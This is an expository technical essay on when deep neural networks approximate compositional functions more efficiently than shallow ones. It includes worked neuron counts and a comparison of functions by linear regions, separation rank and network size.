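The Lipschitz constants of the nodes multiply along each path through the graph. A balanced tree with n inputs has log₂ n levels, so for a fixed constant L at each node the product grows like a power of n. In a chain with L above 1, the product grows exponentially, and no realistic accuracy at the nodes can compensate for that. *Neural Network Approximations of Compositional Functions With Applications to Dynamical Systems* (2020) therefore limits its guarantee to targets whose "features", the quantities in its error bound, do not grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

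The bound also requires the subnetworks to be accurate slightly outside the range that the target uses. Suppose every node multiplies two numbers between −1 and 1, so that L = 1, and every subnetwork's output is 0.01 too high. When all four inputs are 1, the network computes 1.01 × 1.01 + 0.01 = 1.0301 instead of 1. The error is just above 3ε = 0.03 because 1.01 lies outside the interval on which L is 1.

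Errors at the nodes must be small at every point, not just on average. Suppose h₁ always outputs 0, its approximation always outputs 0.001, and g₃ equals h₃ except for a very narrow spike of height 1 where its first input is 0.001. Then g₃ is exact on the values h₁ produces, but the composed network always hits the spike, so it is wrong by about 1 everywhere. Mhaskar and Poggio conclude that the theory needs the uniform norm, the largest gap at any point, and that the usual split of the expected error into bias and variance no longer works. Tang avoids the second problem by using the uniform norm only for the approximation error and the mean squared error for everything else.

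### A tree with 1,024 inputs

Mhaskar and Poggio show that networks with one hidden layer approximate weighted averages of absolute-value neurons in q variables with an error of order N^(−2/q). They apply this rate to a target structured as a balanced binary tree with 1,024 inputs. For a shallow network, the target is a function of 1,024 variables, so the error is of order N^(−1/512). In a network that matches the tree, every subnetwork has two inputs, so the error is of order N^(−1).

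N is the total number of neurons in the shallow network, but the number of neurons at each node in the deep network, whose tree has 1,023 nodes.

Suppose the target error is 0.1 and the unspecified constants are 1. The shallow rate then gives 10^512 neurons. In the deep network, 10 neurons per node give an error of 0.1 at each node, but these errors accumulate. If L = 1, each node needs an error of 0.1/1,023 to keep the total at 0.1, which takes 10,230 neurons per node and about 10.5 million in all. Halving the target error doubles the size of the deep network and multiplies the size of the shallow one by about 10^154.

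Most of this difference comes from requiring the weights to depend continuously on the target. Without that condition, Mhaskar and Poggio give rates of about N^(−0.5015) for the shallow network and N^(−1.25) for the deep one. For an error of 0.01, again with constants of 1, the shallow network needs about 9,700 neurons, while the deep one needs 40 per node, or 41,000 in total, even without accounting for the accumulation of errors. The deep network needs fewer neurons only for smaller errors.

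However, neither shallow rate applies to most of these targets. To belong to the class, a function of q variables needs roughly (q + 3)/2 derivatives, which is 2.5 for two variables but more than 500 for 1,024. A function composed of pieces with 2.5 derivatives usually has no more than 2.5 itself, so it lies outside the class for 1,024 variables.

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, make a fairer comparison by assuming m derivatives in both cases. With n inputs and smooth activations, a shallow network needs on the order of ε^(−n/m) neurons, and a network that matches a binary tree needs on the order of (n − 1)·ε^(−2/m) across all its nodes. For eight inputs, two derivatives and an error of 0.01, these formulas give 100 million and 700 neurons, ignoring constants and the accumulation of errors.

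If the nodes differ, the one that needs the most neurons determines the rate. A node with d inputs and m derivatives needs on the order of ε^(−d/m) neurons. The function |x² − y²| has corners, so approximating it as a general function of two variables takes on the order of ε^(−2) neurons. Splitting it into the polynomial x² − y² and a one-input absolute value reduces this to the order of ε^(−1).

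### Do shallow networks really need more neurons?

The figure of 100 million for shallow networks is an upper bound for all functions with two derivatives, and compositions of simpler functions are a small part of that class. A lower bound exists for the whole class, but the hard functions used to prove it are patterns of independent bumps on a grid. Specifying one of them for eight inputs takes on the order of ε^(−4) bits, while a composition's seven two-variable pieces, if they have two derivatives, take only on the order of ε^(−1) bits each. So almost none of the hard functions are compositions of this kind.

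Some composed targets are not exponentially hard for shallow networks. The average of n numbers can be written as a binary tree of averages, but two ReLU neurons in one hidden layer also compute it. Poggio and colleagues write that shallow networks are "blind" to the target's structure and consider it natural to assume that composed targets are exponentially hard for them. They acknowledge, however, that addition gives depth no advantage, and that nobody has proved that shallow networks do badly on one of their main examples, a polynomial raised to the power 1,024. In *Dimension independent bounds for general shallow networks* (2019), Mhaskar, one of these colleagues, asks which functions shallow networks can already approximate without the curse of dimensionality.

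Poggio and colleagues also give their own theorem about functions of the form f₂(f₁(x)). It gives a lower bound of order 2^(−N/(n−1)) on the error of a shallow network with N neurons, and an upper bound of order N^(−4/n) on the error of a deep one. With 11 inputs and 100 neurons, the shallow error is at least about 0.001 and the deep error at most about 0.19, up to constants. The shallow network could still have the smaller error under these bounds, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for deep networks.

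### Products of many variables

In *The Power of Deeper Networks for Expressing Natural Functions*, Rolnick and Tegmark (2017) prove a gap between deep and shallow networks for a simple composed target, the product x₁x₂⋯x_n. They note that earlier work compared deep networks only with the best known upper bounds for shallow ones. Their proof covers activations σ whose Taylor coefficients at 0 are all nonzero up to degree 2n.

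Four such neurons can multiply two numbers, because

(σ(x + y) + σ(−x − y) − σ(x − y) − σ(y − x)) / (4σ″(0)) = xy + terms of degree four and higher

Replacing x and y with δx and δy and dividing the result by δ² makes the unwanted terms as small as desired. If σ is the exponential function, this gives 1.0033 for 1 × 1 when δ = 0.1, and 1.00003 when δ = 0.01. The network still has four neurons, but its output weights grow from 25 to 2,500. A tree of such multiplications computes the product of n numbers with at most 4n neurons.

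The smallest network with one hidden layer that can approximate the product x₁x₂⋯x_n to within any positive error by changing only its weights has exactly 2^n hidden neurons. To prove the lower bound, Rolnick and Tegmark build a matrix with a row for every subset of the inputs and a column for every neuron. Each entry is the product of that neuron's weights for the inputs in the subset. Differentiating x₁x₂⋯x_n by the inputs in a subset leaves the product of the remaining inputs, which is a different monomial for each subset. A linear dependence between rows would force one between these monomials, but they are linearly independent. The 2^n rows are therefore independent, so the matrix needs at least 2^n columns.

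Multiplying 20 inputs requires 1,048,576 neurons with one hidden layer but at most 80 in a deep network. Networks with several hidden layers can multiply the inputs in groups, then multiply the results in the next layer. For 1,024 inputs, this takes about 1.4 × 10^11 neurons with two hidden layers (groups of 32), 5,456 with five (groups of 4) and 4,092 with ten (pairs). Rolnick and Tegmark conjecture that no network with k hidden layers can do much better than the best grouping, but they prove this only for one hidden layer.

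This only partly answers the objection that shallow networks might do well on composed targets. The exact count does not apply to ReLU networks, which need more and more neurons as the error shrinks, whatever their depth. It also does not give the number of neurons needed for a fixed error such as 0.1. If error were averaged over the inputs, the target would be nearly trivial to approximate, because the product of 20 inputs spread uniformly between −1 and 1 has a root-mean-square size of only 0.000017.

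The domain matters too. Poggio and colleagues state that a deep network can represent the product of n inputs with exponentially fewer units than a shallow one when every input is 1 or −1. They relate this to a theorem of Johan Håstad about circuits of AND and OR gates. Their claim does not hold for ReLU networks, because one hidden layer of n neurons computes the product exactly on these inputs.

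### A function has many decompositions

Mhaskar and Poggio point out that it is meaningless to ask whether a function is compositional. Their example is

(x + 1)·cosh(log((2 + √(3 − 2x − x²))/(x + 1)))

which looks like a deep composition but equals 2 for every x between 0 and 1. They therefore define a compositional function as the whole set of constituent functions on a given graph, and their theorems apply to that set. A different decomposition of the same function can give a different rate.

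By Kolmogorov's theorem, every continuous function can be built from simpler functions, so assuming that a target has this form excludes no continuous function unless the pieces must meet further conditions. The advantage comes from requiring a small graph and smooth pieces with moderate Lipschitz constants.

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, argue that the assumption nevertheless covers nearly every target of practical interest. They call a function of d inputs compositionally sparse if it is a composition of functions that each take at most a small constant number of inputs, and the number of these functions is polynomial in d. They prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. One can unroll the computation into a circuit of logic gates with two or three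 inputs each, using a number of gates polynomial in the running time. ReLU neurons can replace the gates. For bits a and b, max(0, a + b − 1) is a AND b, and 1 − a is NOT a.

Poggio (2025) extends the argument to real-valued functions by rounding inputs and outputs to a fixed number of bits. The resulting network's size is polynomial in the number of bits. The paper, *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, lists the AI model GPT-5 as a co-author.

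The theorem guarantees that small networks exist for such targets, but it cannot explain why depth helps with some and not others. The average of n numbers, for example, is also computable in polynomial time. The circuit also differs from the trees in the earlier theorems, because its gates act on individual bits and its depth can be polynomial rather than logarithmic.

### When the graph is unknown

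The theorem does not provide the graph, and searching for it by trial and error is impractical. Eight inputs can be arranged as the leaves of a binary tree in 135,135 ways, and sixteen inputs in about 6 × 10^15 ways.

Poggio and colleagues point out that the network's graph only has to contain the target's graph. They suggest that this may explain the success of convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring inputs at every level. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, five-layer convolutional networks with and without shared weights both clearly outperformed fully connected networks with two and five layers. This suggests that local connections matter more than weight sharing for these images, but it does not show that the correct labels are a composition of local functions.

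A fully connected network contains every graph that is small enough, but it has more weights than a network built for one graph. Tang proved that it can still learn a composed target at a rate that depends on the largest number of inputs to any node, not on the total number of inputs. If every piece takes two variables and has two derivatives, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as many samples, whether the target has two inputs or 100. *How DNNs break the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) gives a similar result for another type of network. It assumes bounded Lipschitz constants, and its rate depends on the hardest node. The constant in Tang's bound depends on the number of nodes in an unspecified way. Tang also remarks that the assumption of a compositional target is often hard to justify in economics.

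Finding the loss-minimising weights that Tang's theorem requires may take too long. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all polynomial-size circuits from examples if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography relies on them. Polynomial-size circuits are compositionally sparse, so knowing that a target has a small graph would not be enough to learn it efficiently. A learning method would need more information or an easier class of targets.

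### Learning the pieces

Danhofer and colleagues argue that a computable function becomes learnable if there is training data for each constituent function in one of its decompositions. They conjecture that this is why chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps, helps. How much of this training data is necessary and which decomposition a network learns when there are several are still open questions.

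The graph can also be known when the functions are not. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* studies artificial sentences generated from a label at the root of a tree. On each of L levels, every symbol turns into a group of s symbols according to one of m rules, so the sentence has s^L symbols. The paper proves that a convolutional network with L layers, trained one layer at a time, learns to recover the label from the sentence using roughly m^L examples. The network's design uses s, so it groups the right symbols together, but it isn't given the rules. Groups that come from the same symbol carry the same information about the label, so a layer can learn to treat them alike even if it never recovers the rules.

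Earlier work conjectured that a shallow network needs on the order of m^(s^L) examples, but this remains unproven. With m = 4, s = 2 and L = 5, the conjectured number is about 1.8 × 10^19, compared with about 1,000 for the deep network.

Ren and colleagues do not give the network the graph, and their targets, which are sums of products on several levels, may pair the inputs in any way. Testing small products for correlation with the target is enough to find the pairing, because every larger product in the target must be a combination of a few smaller ones that the target also contains. The network size, sample count and running time are polynomial in the numbers of inputs, levels and terms and in 1/κ, where κ is the size of the smallest coefficient.

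For inputs with a normal distribution, the evidence is less complete. According to *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026), Yatin Dandi and colleagues showed in 2025 that deep networks trained by gradient descent learn certain hierarchical targets from far fewer samples than any shallow model. The paper on random hierarchy models, which Dandi co-wrote, describes this result more cautiously. For targets that may require more than any given number of layers, it calls the guarantee partial and conditional, and the need for that depth a conjecture.

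## The same functions under all three measures

The same functions can be ranked in opposite orders by region count, separation rank and network size. The functions compared here have 40 inputs, though one depends on only one of them. For separation rank, the inputs are split into two groups of 20. For network size, the worst-case error allowed is 0.01.

### The sign of an inner product

Take two strings of d bits, x and y, and let x·y be the number of positions where both have a 1. The function (−1)^(x·y) is 1 if that number is even and −1 if it is odd. Its values form a 2^d × 2^d matrix with a row for each x and a column for each y. For d = 2 the matrix is

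| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **00** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **01** | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **10** | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **11** | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Any two different rows are perpendicular. If their strings differ at position i, flipping bit i of y changes the sign of the product of the two entries, so the products cancel in pairs. Each row has length 2^(d/2), so all 2^d singular values equal 2^(d/2), and the separation rank between x and y is 2^d. The function, a product of the factors 1 − 2x_i·y_i, is the earlier example with equal singular values, so the best approximation of rank R leaves a relative squared error of 1 − R/2^d. For two strings of 20 bits, reducing the relative squared error to 1/2 takes 524,288 terms.

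A ReLU network with two hidden layers of d neurons computes the function exactly. In the first layer, neuron i outputs max(0, x_i + y_i − 1), which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The sum s of these outputs is x·y. The second layer computes a zigzag,

1 − 2·max(0, s) + 4·max(0, s − 1) − 4·max(0, s − 2) + …

with the last term containing s − (d − 1). For d = 2 this is 1 − 2·max(0, s) + 4·max(0, s − 1), which gives 1 at s = 0, then 1 − 2 = −1 at s = 1, and 1 − 4 + 4 = 1 at s = 2. In the table, s is 2 only in the bottom right corner and 1 in the six entries that equal −1. For d = 20, the network has 40 neurons.

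A function on bits does not determine a number of linear regions, because that number depends on the values a network takes between the bit strings. For inputs between 0 and 1, this network has 1 + d·2^(d−1) linear regions, or 5 for d = 2. A network that instead computes the product of two bits as min(x_i, y_i) needs one extra neuron and gives the same outputs on all bit strings, but it has d·2^d regions, or 8 for d = 2.

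### One hidden layer and other models

With one hidden layer, d·2^(d−1) neurons are enough to compute the inner product. For each string a, the network has a group of neurons that are all off unless x = a, in which case they compute the zigzag on the sum of the y_i with a_i = 1. For d = 20, this construction takes 10,485,760 neurons.

Safran, Reichman and Valiant based the hard target of *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* on this function, with outputs 0 and 1 instead of 1 and −1. They proved that a network with one hidden layer needs exponential width to get the mean squared error below 1/400, unless its weights are exponentially large. For comparison, the constant function 1/2 has an error of 1/4.

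Their proof has to deal with networks that are right for most strings but wrong for some. It uses the fact that, modulo 2, x·y equals

(x + x′)·(y + y′) + x′·y′ + (x + x′)·y′ + x′·(y + y′)

for any strings x′ and y′. Together, the four terms form one inner product of strings four times as long. Choosing x′ and y′ at random, adding random padding and shuffling the positions makes the long strings look nearly random without changing the answer. Averaging a network's output over many such versions therefore gives the right answer for every x and y. Each version only flips and reorders bits, so the averaged network still has one hidden layer, and a known lower bound for threshold circuits applies to it.

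The inner product is also hard for restricted Boltzmann machines. These models assign an energy to each combination of values of their visible and hidden units, and each interaction joins one visible unit to one hidden unit. If each hidden unit takes whichever of the values 1 and −1 gives the lower energy, it contributes minus the absolute value of a weighted sum of the visible units. The lowest energy is therefore a sum of functions of single weighted sums, as in a network with one hidden layer. Reinhart and De les Coves (2026), in *Going deep, reaching further*, proved that these machines cannot represent the inner product efficiently if their weights are limited in size. Allowing interactions among three units removes this obstacle.

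Even for low-rank approximation, the difficulty depends on how one measures error. *Probabilistic Rank and Matrix Rigidity* (Alman and Williams, 2016) shows that changing a small share of the entries of the Walsh-Hadamard matrix lowers its rank far below 2^d. The squared error is still nearly as large as the sum of the matrix's squared entries, so those few entries must change by a large amount. But *Superlogarithmic-Rank Matrix Rigidity for the Walsh-Hadamard Transform* (Alman, 2026) proves that, in arithmetic modulo 3 and for large d, changing 1% of the entries cannot lower the rank to a small constant times d².

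### The maximum

The maximum of d numbers has d linear regions, one for each input that can be the largest. When the inputs are bits, it equals 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)⋯(1 − x_d). For any split of the inputs into two groups, this is a constant minus a product of two functions, one of each group, so the separation rank is 2.

The maximum of two real numbers has infinite separation rank. Take the n × n matrix with entries max(i, j) and subtract each row from the next. Each difference has ones up to the diagonal and zeros after it. These n − 1 differences and the last row, whose entries are all n, are linearly independent, so the matrix has rank n for every n. The approximation error can still be small. A sum of two products, each a function of one input times a function of the other, approximates the maximum of two random numbers between 0 and 1 with a root-mean-square error of 0.03.

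Whether one hidden layer is enough also depends on the inputs. When the inputs are bits, a network with a single hidden neuron, 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − … − x_d), computes the maximum of any number of them. When they are real numbers, no network with one hidden layer computes the maximum of three or more, because such a network can bend only along complete hyperplanes, whereas the maximum bends along only parts of them. Mukherjee and Basu (2017) pointed out this contrast in *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates* and proved that one hidden layer of 2^n neurons can compute any function of n bits.

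A tournament that compares numbers in pairs computes the maximum of 40 real numbers with 121 neurons in six hidden layers. Brunck and colleagues proved that two hidden layers are enough if the network can be wider. If the numbers are drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1], the constant 40/41 approximates their maximum with a root-mean-square error of only 0.024. But even the best constant is off by 1/2 for the worst input.

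### The sum of squares

The function x₁² + … + x_d² is not piecewise linear, so no function with finitely many linear regions equals it exactly. Its separation rank is 2 for every split of the variables into two groups, because it is a function of one group plus a function of the other.

With 40 inputs between 0 and 1, a total error of 0.01 allows an error of 0.00025 in each input's square. Yarotsky's construction achieves this with five layers of two neurons per square, or 400 neurons in all, if the output is connected to every layer. A network with a single hidden layer needs 881 neurons, so the deep network uses about half as many. For a total error of one millionth, the deep network has 960 neurons and the shallow one has 89,441.

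The sum of squares also separates two kinds of rank. In an arithmetic circuit with one hidden layer, where each channel multiplies one factor per input, the exact sum takes d channels, which is its CP rank. But

((1 + t·x₁²)(1 + t·x₂²)⋯(1 + t·x_d²) − 1) / t

uses only two channels and approaches the sum of squares as t shrinks. With 40 inputs and t = 0.00001, the error is at most 0.008, though the output weights are 100,000. Here functions of CP rank 2 converge to one of CP rank d, whereas the rank of a matrix cannot rise in the limit.

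### The small sawtooth

The tent function composed with itself 20 times, multiplied by 0.001 and applied to one of the 40 inputs, has 1,048,576 linear pieces. It stays within 0.0005 of a constant, so a network with no neurons approximates it to that accuracy, but computing it exactly takes 40 neurons in 20 hidden layers. Its separation rank is 1 because it ignores all inputs on one side of the split.

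Applying the sawtooth instead to the average of two inputs on opposite sides of the split makes the separation rank infinite, but the same constant still approximates the function. A large value of the ratio from *Every Layer Counts*, which is the input radius times the Lipschitz constant divided by the output range, also does not show that a function is hard to approximate. For the original sawtooth on the unit interval, the ratio is 1,048,576 with or without the factor of 0.001, even though a constant approximates this function. Replacing the output range with the tolerated error of 0.01 still gives about 105,000.

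### A product with rank one

Krishnan and Mossel's target function pairs n input bits with the first n primes and multiplies the square roots of the primes whose bits are 1. Its separation rank is 1 for every split, the lowest possible. For 40 bits, a network with one hidden layer needs at least 26.8 billion neurons to compute it exactly, according to their path-counting bound. The inner product of two 20-bit strings also has 40 input bits. Its separation rank is much higher, at 1,048,576, but about 10.5 million neurons are enough to compute it exactly.

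The order reverses if a small relative error is acceptable. The logarithm of the product is a weighted sum of the bits, so the product is the exponential of a single number between 0 and 78.6. Connecting points on the exponential curve at intervals of 0.28 with straight lines keeps the relative error below 1% and takes 281 neurons in one hidden layer. The small threshold circuits that Krishnan and Mossel describe start from the same logarithm. The lower bound of Safran, Reichman and Valiant shows that the inner product still needs exponential width when errors are allowed.

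### Side by side

The last column gives a sufficient number of ReLU neurons, with as many layers as the construction uses. The error is relative for the product of square roots and absolute for the other functions.

| Function of 40 inputs | Linear regions | Separation rank | Neurons for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the inner product, two 20-bit strings | undefined on bits; 10,485,761 in the network above | 1,048,576 | 40 (exact) |
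| Maximum | 40 | infinite; 2 on bits | 121 (exact); 1 on bits |
| Sum of squares | no finite number | 2 | 400 |
| Small sawtooth of one input | 1,048,576 | 1 | 0 |
| Product of square roots of primes | undefined on bits | 1 | 281 |

The sawtooth has far more linear regions than the maximum, but it needs no neurons, while the construction for the maximum uses 121. The inner product has the highest possible separation rank for a function on bits, yet 40 neurons compute it exactly. The product of square roots has separation rank 1, but its network has 281 neurons and only approximates it. The sum of squares has rank 2, and no ReLU network computes it exactly.

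### Comparisons that mix network types

Some of these reversals come from applying a measure outside the setting it was designed for. Montúfar and colleagues proposed the number of linear regions as a measure of a model's flexibility, which is a property of the whole set of functions an architecture can compute. Serra and colleagues also describe individual functions with more regions as more complex, and the sawtooth shows the weakness of that reading. For the sum of squares, the count reflects only that ReLU networks compute functions made of flat pieces, since a network that can multiply computes each square exactly.

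Separation rank has the opposite bias, favoring networks with polynomial nonlinearities. Razin and colleagues note that earlier studies of interactions between inputs concentrated on these networks. For them, a function's separation rank implies a minimum width. To compute the inner product of x and y, an arithmetic circuit needs at least 2^d channels if it combines x and y only in its last hidden layer, but two per layer if it first multiplies each x_i by its partner y_i. These requirements don't apply to ReLU networks, because a single ReLU neuron can have infinite separation rank.

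Cohen and colleagues concluded that, by their analysis, convolutional ReLU networks are inferior to convolutional arithmetic circuits. That ranking concerns how often depth helps and does not hold for every target function. Three ReLU neurons can compute the maximum of two real inputs exactly, but no finite arithmetic circuit can if each input is its own patch, because such a circuit has finite separation rank and the maximum has infinite separation rank.

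Adapting rank to the network can make it a fairer measure. *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions* replaces the multiplication in a tensor product with another associative and commutative operation. If that operation is taking the larger of two numbers, the maximum of d inputs is a single generalized product, so it has rank 1 on real inputs, where its ordinary separation rank is infinite.
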